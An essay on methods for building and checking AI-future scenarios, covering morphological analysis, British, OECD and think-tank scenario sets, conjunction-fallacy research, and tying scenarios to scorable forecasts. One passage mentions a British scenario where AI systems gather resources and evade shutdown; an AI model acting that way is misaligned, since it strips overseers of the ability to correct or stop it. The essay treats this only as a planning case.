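The quickest method is the two-by-two matrix. A group picks the two drivers it considers most important and uncertain, draws them as crossed axes, and writes a story for each of the four quadrants. Wack's unhelpful first attempt at Shell had this form. A group can do it in one meeting, and readers can remember the result, but the writer has to leave out every other uncertainty or choose a value for it arbitrarily.

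Morphological analysis keeps more of the factors. Planners list the possible values of each factor, combine them in every possible way, and delete the combinations whose values can't occur together. The work grows quickly, because each extra yes-or-no factor doubles the number of combinations. Nine factors give 512, and all 25 of the centre's parameters would have given more than 33 million.

Four yes-or-no factors, such as automated AI research, a race between the US and Chinese governments, a binding treaty, and powerful open-weight models, give 16 combinations, which is few enough to check by hand. One rule excludes a race without automated research, on the grounds that governments wouldn't race so hard for modest gains. Another excludes a race alongside a treaty that forbids it. Each rule removes four combinations, but two combinations break both rules, so six are removed and ten remain.

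| Automated AI research | US-China race | Binding treaty | No powerful open-weight models | Powerful open-weight models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | No | Future 1 | Future 2 |
| No | No | Yes | Future 3 | Future 4 |
| Yes | No | No | Future 5 | Future 6 |
| Yes | No | Yes | Future 7 | Future 8 |
| Yes | Yes | No | Future 9 | Future 10 |

In a two-by-two matrix of automated research against open-weight models, the quadrant with automated research but no powerful open models would contain futures 5, 7 and 9. A country that rents American AI might carry on as before in future 5, have its access governed by treaty in 7, and lose access in 9. Someone writing a single story for the quadrant would pick one of these futures, perhaps without noticing the other two.

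Both rules are judgements about politics, and a planner could reasonably reject either. Governments might start racing before anyone has automated research, because they expect it to happen. They might also sign a treaty and cheat. In one of the British stories, countries have agreed on safety standards and suspect each other of evading them. Dropping either rule leaves 12 futures instead of 10, and dropping both restores all 16.

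### From 512 combinations to five scenarios

The Centre for Future Generations did the same with its nine parameters. Judging 512 combinations one at a time would have been tedious, so the team looked at pairs and triplets of values. Ruling out one pair removes a quarter of all the futures. The centre gives four such rules, which fall into two kinds.

| Combination dropped | The centre's reason | Kind of reason | Futures removed by this rule alone |
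|---|---|---|---|
| A US-China race without automated AI research | AI would not become urgent enough for national security | Inconsistent | 128 |
| A clear front-runner, a narrow US lead and no treaty | Both can't be true while companies lead AI development | Inconsistent | 64 |
| Neither automated AI research nor a scalable alignment method | Weaker systems make misalignment less pressing | Less relevant | 128 |
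| Powerful open-weight models without large-scale misuse | Misuse matters more for policy | Less relevant | 128 |

The two rules about inconsistency leave 336 futures. The two about relevance remove 126 of these, more than a third, because the team found them less useful to write about. This leaves 210 futures.

Even the rules for excluding inconsistent scenarios need checking. The centre defines a narrow US lead as the leading American developer being less than a year ahead of the leading Chinese one. That contradicts a scenario in which an American company is at least a year ahead of everyone, but not one in which a Chinese company is, because an American company that has fallen behind is also, literally, less than a year ahead. The centre's rule excludes both scenarios. Its notation for the open-weight rule is also reversed and, as written, would delete the scenarios with misuse and keep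 the ones without.

The centre says it left out a scenario with powerful open models but no large-scale misuse "not because it is unlikely" but to concentrate on the cases that policymakers most need to anticipate, and to keep the number of scenarios manageable. If every powerful open model in a set comes with a disaster, however, a minister may conclude that open models cause disasters, when the scenario writers had only chosen to pair the two. The bias grows if officials later count how many scenarios a particular safeguard would help in. For the country choosing between renting and building, the omitted scenario is also the one in which building data centres would pay off best.

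The published scenarios bring back some of that world. In one ending, free models keep prices low and the worst harms never happen, though companies have released only older or smaller models. The other relevance rule had a drawback too. In one of the British stories, AI progress slows but operators still occasionally lose control of systems that gather resources and evade shutdown, a combination that the centre had treated as less critical. Planners left with hundreds of futures have to drop some for lack of relevance, but they should at least publish a list of what they dropped and why, so that readers facing a different decision can restore the futures they need.

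The team then grouped the surviving combinations by the story they told. If changing one parameter made little difference to a story, the two versions became one. This gave ten narratives, which reviewers' comments and later events reshaped into the five scenarios of the Centre for Future Generations' *The future of AI*, each with two endings:

- Plateau: AI hits technical limits and settles into useful but narrow applications.
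- Big AI: a few companies dominate with capable agents that still need human oversight.
- Diplomacy: a major incident slows development, which then either continues under control or gives way to renewed competition.
- Arms Race: the US and China compete through state-backed projects.
- Take-off: automated research leads to artificial superintelligence.

The Centre for Future Generations plots its five scenarios on two axes, the speed of progress and how concentrated development is, but warns that the dimensions are imprecise and the positions approximate. This is a good use for a matrix because it gives readers a simple map of scenarios that still draw on nine factors.

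### Choosing for difference

If planners have time to write only five of ten possible futures, picking the five likeliest often gives them scenarios that resemble each other. In an example with invented numbers, automated research has a 70 percent chance of happening. If it happens, a race has a 50 percent chance, a treaty 10 percent, and neither 40 percent. If it doesn't, a treaty has a 10 percent chance. Powerful open models have a 70 percent chance in every case. The four likeliest futures are then 10, 6, 2 and 9, at 24.5, 19.6, 18.9 and 10.5 percent. None of them has a treaty, and futures 9 and 10 differ only in whether powerful open models exist.

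A simple alternative is to take the futures with an even number of yeses in the table, counting open models as one of the four answers. These are futures 1, 4, 6, 7 and 9, and any two of them differ in at least two factors. They include a treaty with automated research, a treaty without it, and a race. Future 4, a treaty and open models without automated research, looks odd at first, and few people would have thought of it unprompted. A writer has to work out how it could come about. Perhaps criminals use a downloaded model in an attack that frightens governments into an agreement.

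*Polyscene* (Abdelwahed, Espasa and Meneguzzi, 2026) presents a program that chooses scenarios for their differences. An analyst describes a situation, the events that could happen in it, and the drivers that matter. The program searches every permitted chain of events up to a set length and keeps one story for each different outcome on those drivers. It does not rank stories by likelihood, so it does not favor familiar futures.

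In one trial, each driver was whether a particular pair among six countries was at war. The 15 pairs allow 32,768 outcomes. Starting from the situation on 1 January 2021 and allowing five events, the program found eight outcomes, and across these eight, five pairs went to war. Three of those pairs fought within the next five years: Russia and Ukraine, Iran and Israel, and Iran and the US. The other two did not, and neither did any pair that stayed at peace in all eight outcomes. However, the researchers chose the six countries after all three wars had begun, and they present the comparison as an illustration, not a test.

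The program's failures are more useful to anyone planning a workshop. When drought restricted the Panama Canal, the shipping company Maersk moved some cargo across Panama by rail. The program could not have produced that scenario, because its model had no railway. Likewise, if nobody in a workshop thinks of a driver at the start, no later step will add it.

### Writing the stories and attacking them

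The program tests whether a story is believable partly by checking that each accident leads somebody to do something. This test is also useful to human authors, who should cut a chip shortage from an AI scenario if it changes nobody's behaviour. Abdelwahed and colleagues note that stories drafted by language models read smoothly but are often inconsistent.

The Centre for Future Generations wrote its scenarios year by year, because AI changes quickly enough for the order of events to matter. Scenarios with similar early years shared an opening up to the event that separated them. If a scenario had no powerful open models, the Centre explained why. In Plateau, the largest models keep growing through an economic downturn because companies have already paid for the data centres. Explanations like these let critics challenge a single step instead of the whole scenario.

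The centre then gave drafts to about 20 outside experts, mostly from research groups, universities and civil society, and left out people working directly in industry. It asked them both general and specific questions. For example, it asked a biosecurity specialist whether the account of AI-designed weapons was believable. The centre had assumed that an arms race would end in open conflict, but reviewers argued that rivals might settle into a long standoff, so Arms Race now has an ending of each kind.

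Reviewers are most useful when they don't share the authors' assumptions, but the field is small. Hamish Hobbs and Dexter Docherty contributed to the centre's project and also helped write the set published by the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries. Hobbs also advised on the 2026 British scenarios. Because of this overlap, agreement among the three sets is weaker evidence than it would be if three separate groups had produced them.

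### The British and OECD sets

The British officials built their first set as the centre did, but with fewer factors. They gave each of their five uncertainties two extreme outcomes, making 32 combinations, then cut the list to 13 by testing every outcome against every other. Experts then voted for the five most varied and interesting combinations. Over 70 experts contributed, but the officials were working quickly for the AI Safety Summit of November 2023 and acknowledged that they might have missed evidence.

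For the 2026 set, the Government Office for Science kept the method and rewrote all the stories. It also made job displacement a sixth uncertainty, because reviewers had objected to combining how widely people use AI with its effect on employment. Each story gets a score from 1 to 5 on each uncertainty, where 5 means, for example, the most capable AI, the widest access to it, or the most jobs displaced.

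| Scenario for 2030 | Capability | Access | Security | Adoption | Job displacement | Global cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | 1 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Open Frontier | 1 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Augmented Growth | 3 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 5 |
| Transformation Economy | 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Take-Off | 5 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 1 |

The separate column for jobs was worth adding because it distinguishes Augmented Growth from Transformation Economy. AI is equally capable in both scenarios and can do most of a remote worker's tasks. In Augmented Growth, employers and the law keep people involved in most tasks, and unemployment stays stable. In Transformation Economy, firms automate whole roles, and unemployment reaches recession levels. A team that treats job loss as a consequence of capability, as the Centre for Future Generations did, would have trouble finding both scenarios.

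The OECD paper *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues, 2026) describes four broad classes of scenario, in which AI progress stalls, slows, continues or accelerates. If progress stalls, AI in 2030 does tasks that take people hours, with a lot of supervision, and if it continues, AI does professional tasks that take a month. The four differ mainly in speed, so they are a good baseline for AI's abilities but little help in exploring who controls it or who loses work. The paper also has eight variants, some of which differ in more than speed. In "Digital-Only AI", for instance, software advances much further than robots, which matters a great deal to a government planning for care homes.

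The British and OECD scenario sets differ on the slowest future. In the OECD set, Hobbs and colleagues included a plateau at roughly the level of late 2025. Four months later, the British officials left it out, and even their lowest capability score represents systems substantially better than those of 2026. A planner who takes the possibility of a stall seriously would have to add it to the British set.

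### Common faults

A set of scenarios can look varied even though they all depend on the same unstated assumption. One way to find such an assumption is to look down the columns of a table like the one above for a score that never changes or two scores that rise together. In the British table, every scenario with a capability score of 3 or more has an adoption score of 4 or 5, so none combines capable AI with low adoption. The officials say they generally assumed that better AI would be used more.

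Their first set did include such a future, with capability at 5 and adoption at 2, but in 2026 they merged it into Take-Off, where adoption is 4. The set therefore no longer has a scenario that reflects the argument in AI as Normal Technology that deciding and delivering resist automation however good the models are. Britain's health department narrowed the range further by treating high capability as given and adapting only the last three scenarios. Although it counts the depth of adoption among its main uncertainties, its starting points did not include a hospital service that buys capable AI and hardly uses it.

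Some shared assumptions are deliberate and do no harm if readers know about them. The British scenarios all leave out new UK government policies so that officials can use the scenarios to test policies. This omission is also why no scenario in the first set was largely benign. A reader who missed the explanation might have taken the set as evidence that AI will go badly.

Another fault is including a middle case that readers can default to. If the scenarios are slow, medium and fast, most readers will plan for medium and largely ignore the others. The OECD paper's four classes have no exact middle, though "slows" and "continues" still look like the sensible choices. The British officials did better by putting two very different job markets at the middle level of capability, so readers who default to that level still have to choose between them.

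Authors also make the mistake of writing scenarios that differ in how well they end rather than in what causes the ending. If everyone cooperates in one scenario and nobody does in the other, a planner learns only that cooperation is good. The good and bad endings of Plateau, "A bright winter" and "Decentralised mayhem", depend on the result of a training run in 2027. In the good ending, the new model disappoints, investors leave, and society has time to adapt. In the bad one, the model works, a rival releases one almost as good, and hackers strip out its safeguards. Technical success leads to the worse ending, and planners can watch for the result of the training run.

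Finally, many sets have no date for revision. A cutoff date, such as October 2025 for the OECD paper or April 2025 for the Centre for Future Generations, shows how old the evidence is, but not when to stop relying on the scenarios. Britain's first set was written for a summit in 2023, published in April 2025 and replaced in June 2026. Authors should name a date for the next revision and an event that would bring it forward. The most obvious event is AI developing in a way that falls outside the range of the scenarios. At the lowest capability score in the 2026 British set, AI in 2030 supports scientific discoveries but can't drive breakthroughs on its own. Three months after that set was published, OpenAI published its solution to the Millennium Prize Problem on fluid flow, so in mathematics AI had already passed the lowest level the officials had set for 2030.

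## Checking how a detailed story changes judgements of likelihood

Causal links make a scenario easier to believe, even though each one usually lowers the chance that the whole story will come true. A minister can therefore finish a scenario more convinced of its ending than the evidence justifies, even after reading on the first page that it isn't a prediction. Psychologists have measured this effect many times, but they have also found that scenarios sometimes improve people's judgement. The difference seems to depend largely on what people do with the scenarios besides reading them.

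### Why added detail can't raise a probability

Take any two events, A and B. Whenever A happens, B either happens too or doesn't. These cases can't overlap, so their probabilities add up to the probability of A:

P(A) = P(A and B) + P(A and not B)

P(A) is the sum of P(A and B) and P(A and not B). No probability is below zero, so P(A and B) can't exceed P(A). P(A and B) equals P(A) only if A has no chance of happening without B. This holds whether or not one event causes the other, and it applies to personal estimates about 2030 as well as to observed frequencies, such as how often it rains.

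The US government could take control of a leading AI company by 2030 after Chinese spies steal the company's best model, but it could also do so after an accident or because the company was going bankrupt. A takeover by 2030 is therefore at least as likely as a takeover by 2030 that follows a theft. Many readers would still find the version with the theft more convincing, because it explains why the government would act.

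*Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1983) describes the conjunction fallacy, which is judging two events together to be more likely than one of them alone. In the paper's best-known test, 142 students read about Linda, who is 31, outspoken and very bright, and who cared deeply about discrimination when she was a philosophy student. Asked whether it was more probable that Linda is a bank teller or that she is a bank teller and active in the feminist movement, 85 percent chose the second, even though every feminist bank teller is a bank teller.

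Some students may have taken "bank teller" to mean a bank teller who isn't a feminist. Tversky and Kahneman therefore had another group rate the probability of each description from 1 to 9, which gives people no reason to read it that way, and 82 percent still rated the longer one higher. When students were asked which description they would bet on for a $10 prize, 56 percent chose the longer one. Graduate students who had taken several statistics courses did better on the rating task, but 36 percent still made the mistake.

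### The forecasters in Istanbul

The Linda problem depends on a stereotype, but planners' stories usually link causes and effects. Tversky and Kahneman expected that adding a cause would also make a story seem more likely. In April 1982 they asked 245 students to judge the likelihood of events in 1983. Half saw only an outcome, and the other half saw the same outcome with a cause. That July they repeated the test with 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul. Most were professional analysts, and many had used scenarios in their work.

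| Who judged | Outcome alone | Average estimate | Outcome with a cause | Average estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students | A flood in North America drowns more than 1,000 people | 2.2% | An earthquake in California causes a flood that drowns more than 1,000 people | 3.1% |
| Forecasters | The US and the Soviet Union suspend all diplomatic relations | 0.14% | The Soviet Union invades Poland, and the two powers suspend all diplomatic relations | 0.47% |
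| Forecasters | US oil consumption falls by 30 percent | 0.22% | Oil prices rise dramatically, and US oil consumption falls by 30 percent | 0.36% |

The forecasters assigned more than three times the probability to the invasion and the diplomatic break together that their colleagues assigned to the break alone. The effect was smaller for the oil forecast, perhaps because anyone who hears of a huge fall in consumption already thinks of high prices.

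Each forecaster saw only one version, so none of them contradicted themselves. That makes the experiment more like real life, where someone who reads a scenario rarely sees the bare outcome next to it. But it also means the results can't show which group was wrong. The forecasters who saw only the break may have forgotten about Poland and guessed too low, or the others may have found the invasion so gripping that they guessed too high. Both possibilities matter to planners, because a story can remind people of something real as well as mislead them.

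Tversky and Kahneman suggest that people find it easier to judge how likely a break in US–Soviet diplomatic relations would be if the Soviet Union had invaded Poland. That probability is fairly high, and it raises their estimate of both events happening. They found that a cause or motive tends to have this effect when it explains the outcome well, seems fairly likely in itself, and isn't the first thing that comes to mind. Good scenario authors look for causes of this kind. However, Tversky and Kahneman designed their problems to produce the error, so the results don't show how often it happens in ordinary planning.

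### Canada at 158 percent

In chapter 7 of his 2005 book, *Expert Political Judgment*, Tetlock reports testing whether scenario exercises would help the political experts whose forecasts he had been collecting. Consultants were selling such exercises as a way to reduce overconfidence, reasoning that people who imagine many futures will be less sure of their own predictions. Tetlock had experts imagine in detail how the Japanese economy might develop and how Canada might break up, at a time when many people in Quebec wanted independence.

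According to a summary on the economics site Econlib, the experts' probabilities for the possible outcomes added up to about 100 percent before the exercise. Afterwards, the average expert's probabilities for Canada added up to 158 percent. LeCompte's review of *Expert Political Judgment* adds that the effect grew with the amount of detail and was stronger for stories of change than for stories in which things stayed the same.

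Detailed scenarios swayed experts' judgements of likelihood more than those of people with only a general knowledge of the subject, and they swayed open-minded experts most of all. Tetlock calls these experts "foxes" because they draw on many ideas and criticise their own. In the rest of his research, they forecast better than "hedgehogs", who explain everything with one big theory. But when they had to imagine Alberta drifting towards the United States, the foxes took the idea seriously, while the hedgehogs stubbornly dismissed it and so were less swayed.

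Dividing each estimate by 1.58 would bring the total back to 100 percent, but it wouldn't restore the original judgement. The expert in this invented example raised the chances of the two kinds of break-up much more than the chance that Canada stays together.

| Outcome | Before the exercise | After the exercise | After, scaled to 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canada stays together | 60% | 63% | 40% |
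| Quebec leaves and the rest stays united | 30% | 55% | 35% |
| Quebec leaves and the rest breaks up too | 10% | 40% | 25% |
| Total | 100% | 158% | 100% |

After scaling, the expert thinks a complete break-up is two and a half times as likely as before, without learning anything new about Canada. LeCompte reports that when Tetlock pointed out the faulty totals, foxes tended to keep the proportions from the exercise, much as in the last column, while hedgehogs tended to return to their earlier forecasts.

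Canada stayed together, so the invented expert's Brier score on that question would have worsened from 0.16 to 0.36. According to Econlib, Tetlock's real experts also became less accurate because they had raised their probabilities for events that didn't happen. LeCompte calls the evidence on accuracy limited, which seems fair. An exercise that makes change seem more likely will make forecasts less accurate whenever little changes. If someone had run it in 2021 with the forecasters who expected AI to score 13 percent on the MATH test, it might well have improved their forecasts. But it would also have raised them if AI had been about to stall, so a planner can't treat the increase as evidence of coming progress.

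### How unpacking an event raises its probability

Tversky and the psychologist Derek Koehler proposed an explanation for totals above 100 percent in *Support Theory* (1994). They argue that people assign probabilities to descriptions of events, so two descriptions of the same event can get different numbers. When someone weighs a hypothesis A against its alternative B,

judged probability of A = s(A) / (s(A) + s(B))

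where s is "support", the strength of the evidence for each that comes to mind. Support usually rises when someone "unpacks" a description into separate cases, because the cases remind people of possibilities they had overlooked or make those possibilities more vivid.

Suppose an official assigns a support of 15 to a stall in AI progress before 2030 and 85 to no stall, and so puts the chance of a stall at 15 percent. A colleague asks separately about a technical plateau, a chip shortage, tighter credit, a public backlash and new regulation. The official assigns these 8, 6, 6, 3 and 4, for a total of 27. The judged probability of a stall is now 27/(27 + 85), or 24 percent. If the colleague also asked about the different ways progress could continue, and their support totalled 153, the probability would return to 15 percent. Someone who unpacks only one side can therefore move a forecast without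 offering any evidence.

With two outcomes, the formula's probabilities always add up to 100 percent. With more, the total can exceed 100 percent because people tend to judge each outcome against a vague "anything else" that gets too little support. Suppose each of three outcomes has a support of 50 when considered by itself, but any two lumped together as "anything else" have only 70. Each outcome then gets 50/120, or about 42 percent, and the total is 125 percent. The Canadian experts may have done something like this. The Istanbul forecasters went further and rated one specific kind of diplomatic break as more likely than a diplomatic break of any kind, which the theory allows but doesn't require.

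Imagining an event can also make it seem more likely. Before the 1976 US presidential election, the psychologist John Carroll asked some people to imagine Jimmy Carter winning and others to imagine Gerald Ford winning. Each group then thought the win it had imagined was more likely. In experiments published in 1977, Lee Ross and colleagues had people read a psychiatric patient's case history and explain why a particular event, such as the patient's suicide, might have happened later. People who had explained an event thought it more likely, even when they knew from the start that it was hypothetical. A label saying "this is not a forecast" may therefore do less than intended to stop readers from judging a story more likely, particularly if they go on to explain it to somebody else.

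### Experiments in which scenarios helped

People who are asked for a range that is 90 percent sure to contain the right answer usually give one that is too narrow. Schoemaker proposed in 1993 that scenario planning uses one bias to counter another. If stories make unusual outcomes seem more likely than they are, they might lead overconfident people to widen their ranges. In his experiments, MBA students gave wider ranges for quantities such as a profit margin or market share after they had used scenarios.

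Three years later Kuhn and Sniezek found the opposite. Their psychology students forecast quantities five decades ahead, such as the murder rate in Chicago, and those who had read scenarios were more confident than a control group. Phadnis, Caplice and colleagues (2014) summarise both results in *Effect of Scenario Planning on Field Experts' Judgment of Long-Range Investment Decisions*. They point out that only the later study had a control group, and that the MBA students knew more about what they were forecasting. In a more favourable 2013 study by Meissner and Wulf, students who used scenarios became less sensitive to how a choice was worded. These students also rated their decisions as better, but that is weak evidence that the decisions were better.

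All these experiments used students. Phadnis and colleagues instead ran three one-day workshops for American transport agencies, at which company executives, government planners and other experts judged investments in roads, railways and ports over the next 30 years. The organisers assigned each expert at random to one of several scenarios, keeping a similar mix of organisations in each group. In all three workshops, the experts gave their opinions before seeing any scenario and again after an afternoon comparing all the scenarios. In two of the workshops, they also gave their opinions after a morning spent on their assigned scenario.

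At the workshop for a seaport, experts changed 71 percent of their judgements about investments over the morning. When a group had voted an investment useful in its scenario, 63 percent of the changed judgements became more favourable to it, compared with 47 percent for all investments. When a group had voted an investment wasteful, 69 percent became less favourable, compared with 53 percent overall. Some of this match was bound to occur because the same experts cast the votes and changed their judgements, but it still fits the idea that people who spend a morning thinking about one future come to prefer what would work in it. Experts who had been certain beforehand changed only 37 percent of their judgements.

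The seaport experts' average confidence was almost the same at the end of the day (81.4 percent) as before they had seen any scenario (81.1 percent), although 69 percent of their judgements had changed. Asking people how sure they feel will therefore not reveal whether a scenario has influenced them. A ministry that circulates a single detailed scenario, such as AI 2027, could shift its officials' views on policy without anyone noticing.

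In the third workshop, the experts shifted towards more flexible strategies, a change that planners might welcome. They chose the least flexible strategy, committing money to specific projects, in 65 percent of cases before the workshop and 50 percent afterwards. The share for a more flexible strategy rose from 12 to 23 percent. None of the workshops had a control group, so a day of talking to colleagues might have had the same effect without any scenarios. It is also too early to tell whether the new judgements were better, because the investments have decades left to run.

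The forecasting tournament that Tetlock's team won provides a better test, because its questions had answers that could be checked. In the first year, the team randomly assigned some volunteers to training in probability and others to training in scenarios. *Better forecasting*, a summary of the research, reports that both kinds improved Brier scores by around 10 percent, with less than an hour of training a year. That would lower a score of 0.20 to about 0.18.

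The result supports storytelling less than it seems to, because the scenario training didn't ask people to read a vivid narrative and say how likely it felt. AI Impacts quotes the researchers as saying that the training started with the rule that probabilities must add up correctly, a rule the Canadian experts broke. Trainees then learned to question their assumptions, find the main causes, and use best and worst cases to set a sensible range.

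The probability training taught people, among other things, to look up how often similar events had happened before. In later years the team merged the two courses and asked forecasters which of the taught principles they had used for each forecast. Only the use of comparison classes, meaning records of similar past events, was correlated with greater accuracy, which doesn't show that it made forecasts more accurate. Similar events are also easier to find for the tournament's short-range political questions than for AI in 2035.

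Scenarios also seem to help people judge the past. Experts often remember their old forecasts as more accurate than they were. According to LeCompte, an exercise in Tetlock's research that took experts back to conditions at the time partly corrected these memories. A team reviewing its 2023 AI forecasts could do the same exercise, although reading the original documents would be more reliable.

### Multiplying ten steps, and when it misleads

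A reader who suspects that a story is too persuasive can estimate the probability of each step, given the ones before it, and multiply them. Ten steps at 80 percent each come to about 11 percent, as in the earlier example of a best-guess scenario. Even if each step has a 90 percent chance, which most people would call very likely, the chance that all ten come true is only about 35 percent.

Multiplying the probabilities of a story's steps gives its overall probability only if each one assumes that all the earlier steps have happened. People find this hard to imagine and often judge every step by how things look today. The result can then be far too low when one underlying cause drives many of the steps.

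Suppose there is a 60 percent chance that AI progress is fast over the next few years. Each of ten steps in a story has a 95 percent chance of happening if progress is fast and a 7.5 percent chance if it isn't. Seen from today, each step has a 60 percent chance (0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.075), and multiplying ten of these gives 0.6 percent. The true figure is about 36 percent, which is almost entirely the chance of fast progress (0.6) times the chance that all ten steps then happen (0.95¹⁰, or about 0.6). Multiplying the ten chances ignores the fact that the first few steps, if they happen, are strong evidence of fast progress and make all the others likely.

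People can also get a lower answer by cutting the story into smaller pieces. If a critic splits each of ten 90 percent steps in two and gives every half 90 percent as well, the total falls from 35 to 12 percent, although the story is the same. In 2015 the forecaster Nate Silver divided Donald Trump's route to the Republican presidential nomination into six stages. With a 50 percent chance of surviving each one, Trump's overall chance came to about 2 percent. Trump won the nomination, though one result can't prove that 2 percent was wrong. But a candidate who has survived four stages is probably stronger than he first looked, and should get more than 50 percent for the fifth. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of AI, named this mistake the multiple-stage fallacy.

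Correctly multiplying the probabilities of a story's steps gives the probability of the whole story, but most readers care more about the ending. In the software example, there is a 45 percent chance that AI will be doing most of engineers' 2024 work by the end of 2030. A ten-step story with an 11 percent chance of coming true could describe one way of getting there, and the other 34 points would come from routes that the story leaves out. Showing that the story is unlikely therefore does almost nothing to undermine the forecast.

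People are bad at counting these other routes. Tversky and Kahneman warn that judging by scenarios favours outcomes that need a chain of likely steps, such as a careful plan succeeding, over equally probable outcomes that could happen in many unlikely ways, such as the plan failing. In a 1978 experiment, Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein gave people a list of reasons why a car might not start and asked for the probability of each. Some people got a list with several causes left out. They should have added the probability of the missing causes to "all other problems", but they added only a small part of it. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Managing Overconfidence* draws the lesson that people overlook possibilities they aren't shown.

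A detailed story can bias judgements of likelihood in either direction. A government reading a detailed plan for keeping AI under control will probably overrate the plan's chances, because the plan can fail in dozens of ways that it doesn't mention. The same government may underrate the chance of a serious AI accident after someone shows that one particular accident is far-fetched.

### Checks to run on a story

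These checks take perhaps an hour for one scenario, and they work best in this order.

1. **Estimate the end state before reading the story.** Someone who hasn't read it should tell the readers only the ending, worded so that it can be settled later, and each reader should write down a probability. Afterwards they write down a second number and the reason for any change. It's a good reason if the story contained a fact they didn't know or a route they had missed. It isn't a good reason that the story felt real. The end state must also be at least as likely as the whole story. An Istanbul forecaster who gave 0.14 percent to a diplomatic break and then 0.47 percent to an invasion and a break would have to raise the first number or lower the second.

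2. **Write a rival story of equal detail.** It should start from the same facts, reach a different ending, and have about as many steps, named actors and causes as the original. A one-paragraph rival to a 70-page scenario will lose however good its argument is, because readers will have unpacked only one side. It is best to ask someone who doubts the original to write it. AI Impacts reports that superforecasters commonly appoint a "red team" to argue against whatever most of them believe. The rival will make its own ending seem likelier too, so this check is unsafe without the next one.

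3. **List every outcome and make the probabilities add up to 100 percent.** The outcomes must not overlap, and the list needs an entry for "something else". In three experiments by Haran, Moore and Morewedge, people divided the whole range of possible answers into intervals and gave each one a probability. This made them less overconfident, and they considered a broader range of values even when they later went back to the usual way of giving a range.

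4. **Ask for counts as well as percentages.** Tversky and Kahneman asked students what percentage of men in a health survey had had a heart attack, and what percentage were over 55 and had had one. The second figure can't be higher, but 65 percent of students made it higher. When they also had to estimate how many men were over 55, 31 percent did so. When the question was about 100 men instead of percentages, 25 percent did, and with both changes only 11 percent. For a scenario, this means asking, "Out of 100 futures that fit what we know today, in how many does this step happen, in how many does the ending happen, and in how many do both?"

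If the chances given to yes and no add up to more than 100 percent, readers should go back to the forecasts they wrote down at the start. Suppose an official gave the software question a 45 percent chance of a yes before reading anything. After a detailed story that ends in a yes, the official raises this to 65 percent, and after an equally detailed story that ends in a no, the official gives the no 60 percent. Scaling the 125 percent total down to 100 gives 52 percent for a yes, but that figure still depends on which story was better written. If the official's notes show that the stories added only a route to a yes that the official had missed, with perhaps a 3 percent chance, the new forecast should be 48 percent.

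## Linking scenarios to forecasts that can be scored

Planners can use a scenario to choose questions for forecasters, but they shouldn't take probabilities from it. A scenario set in 2035 usually depends on events that would have to happen by 2027 or 2028. Forecasters can estimate the probabilities of those earlier events, and their estimates help planners see which of their scenarios is becoming more likely.

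Scoblic and Tetlock (2020) proposed this method in *A Better Crystal Ball*, published in *Foreign Affairs*. They argue that a set of scenarios covers too much of the future to act on, while a single forecast covers too little. Even the best forecasters do barely better than guessing on events three to five years away, so they can't usefully predict which scenario for 2050 will come true. Scoblic and Tetlock suggest instead asking forecasters a question cluster, a varied group of short-range questions whose answers depend on which scenario is emerging.

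Their example uses four futures for China in 2050, from "Triumphant China" to "Imploding China", which RAND had published that summer. To watch for the triumphant path, they would ask whether China would control Itu Aba, a Taiwanese-held island in the South China Sea, at the end of 2020, and whether its economy would grow by more than 10 percent in 2023. They would also ask when its state television network would overtake Voice of America among African viewers. If the chance of China taking the island rose from 10 to 20 percent, the US Navy would want to know, but that rise alone shouldn't settle whether China was on the triumphant path. If the forecasts for all these events rose together, the US might rethink its strategy before any of them had happened.

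Taiwan still held the island at the end of 2020, and China's economy grew by about 5 percent in 2023. Planners could learn little from either result, because a yes to either forecast question was unlikely in all four futures. Even a triumphant China would have struggled to grow by 10 percent, given the size of its economy. A lower growth threshold, perhaps 6 percent, would have distinguished better between the futures.

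Intelligence agencies have watched for warning signs, such as large troop movements, since the early 1960s. Scoblic and Tetlock see two weaknesses in this approach. People who have imagined a scenario tend to find evidence for it, and they judge poorly which events matter. Exact questions leave less room for interpretation, and questions that could disprove a scenario counter the tendency to confirm it. A varied cluster of questions also keeps one unimportant event from dominating, and a forecast can change before the event occurs. These arguments are sensible, but the essay reports no trial showing that planners make better decisions with question clusters than without them.

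### Integrated Strategic Forecasting

*Future Indices*, from the Georgetown University think tank CSET, connected three scenarios for technology and security in 2025 to forecasts from Foretell, CSET's public forecasting website. The forecasting programme later moved to the University of Maryland and then to RAND, which ran the platform from 2024 to 2026. The RAND archive lists 3,433 forecasters and 409 questions, 298 of them scored. Anyone can use this record to check how accurate the crowd was, but not whether the questions were matched to the right scenarios.

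In 2026 RAND and the forecasting website Metaculus published a fuller procedure, Integrated Strategic Forecasting. It has five steps.

1. Project managers, subject experts and the people who will use the results agree on the topic, the objectives, the period and the limits.
2. The team writes scenarios by an ordinary method, breaks them down and turns the pieces into forecasting questions. RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Issue Decomposition* (2022) supplies the vocabulary. A driver directly influences the issue, a sub-driver is one part of a driver, and a signal is a metric or event that shows how a driver is changing. (A signal is a signpost, if it is more likely in some scenarios than in others.) The team keeps the questions with the highest value of information, meaning those whose answers would most improve a decision.
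3. The team arranges the questions on a map, grouped by signal and driver, and decides which matter most.
4. As forecasts change, the team feeds the probabilities and the forecasters' reasons back into the scenarios. When an answer is surprising or contradicts a key assumption, the team reconsiders the scenarios and the breakdown.
5. The team briefs policymakers and starts again, in time with the organisation's planning calendar.

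The procedure's AI example is a map for the question "How will AI change now that companies sell agents as desktop products?" Metaculus's AI drew it in Radiant, an app for mapping how forecasts relate to one another. A tax office deciding what agents may do on its staff's computers could build its own map from the same question. The rows below are invented.

| Driver | Signal | Question for forecasters | A yes is likelier if |
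|---|---|---|---|
| Reliability | Sellers accept responsibility for mistakes | Before 2028, will any of five named sellers publish standard terms that promise to pay for losses caused by its desktop agent? | Agents become trusted staff |
| Security | Criminals take over agents | Before July 2027, will the national cybersecurity agency report a data theft from a public body through a hijacked desktop agent? | Organisations restrict agents |
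| Law | Regulators punish misuse | Before 2028, will the data-protection regulator fine an employer for what an agent did with personal data? | Organisations restrict agents |

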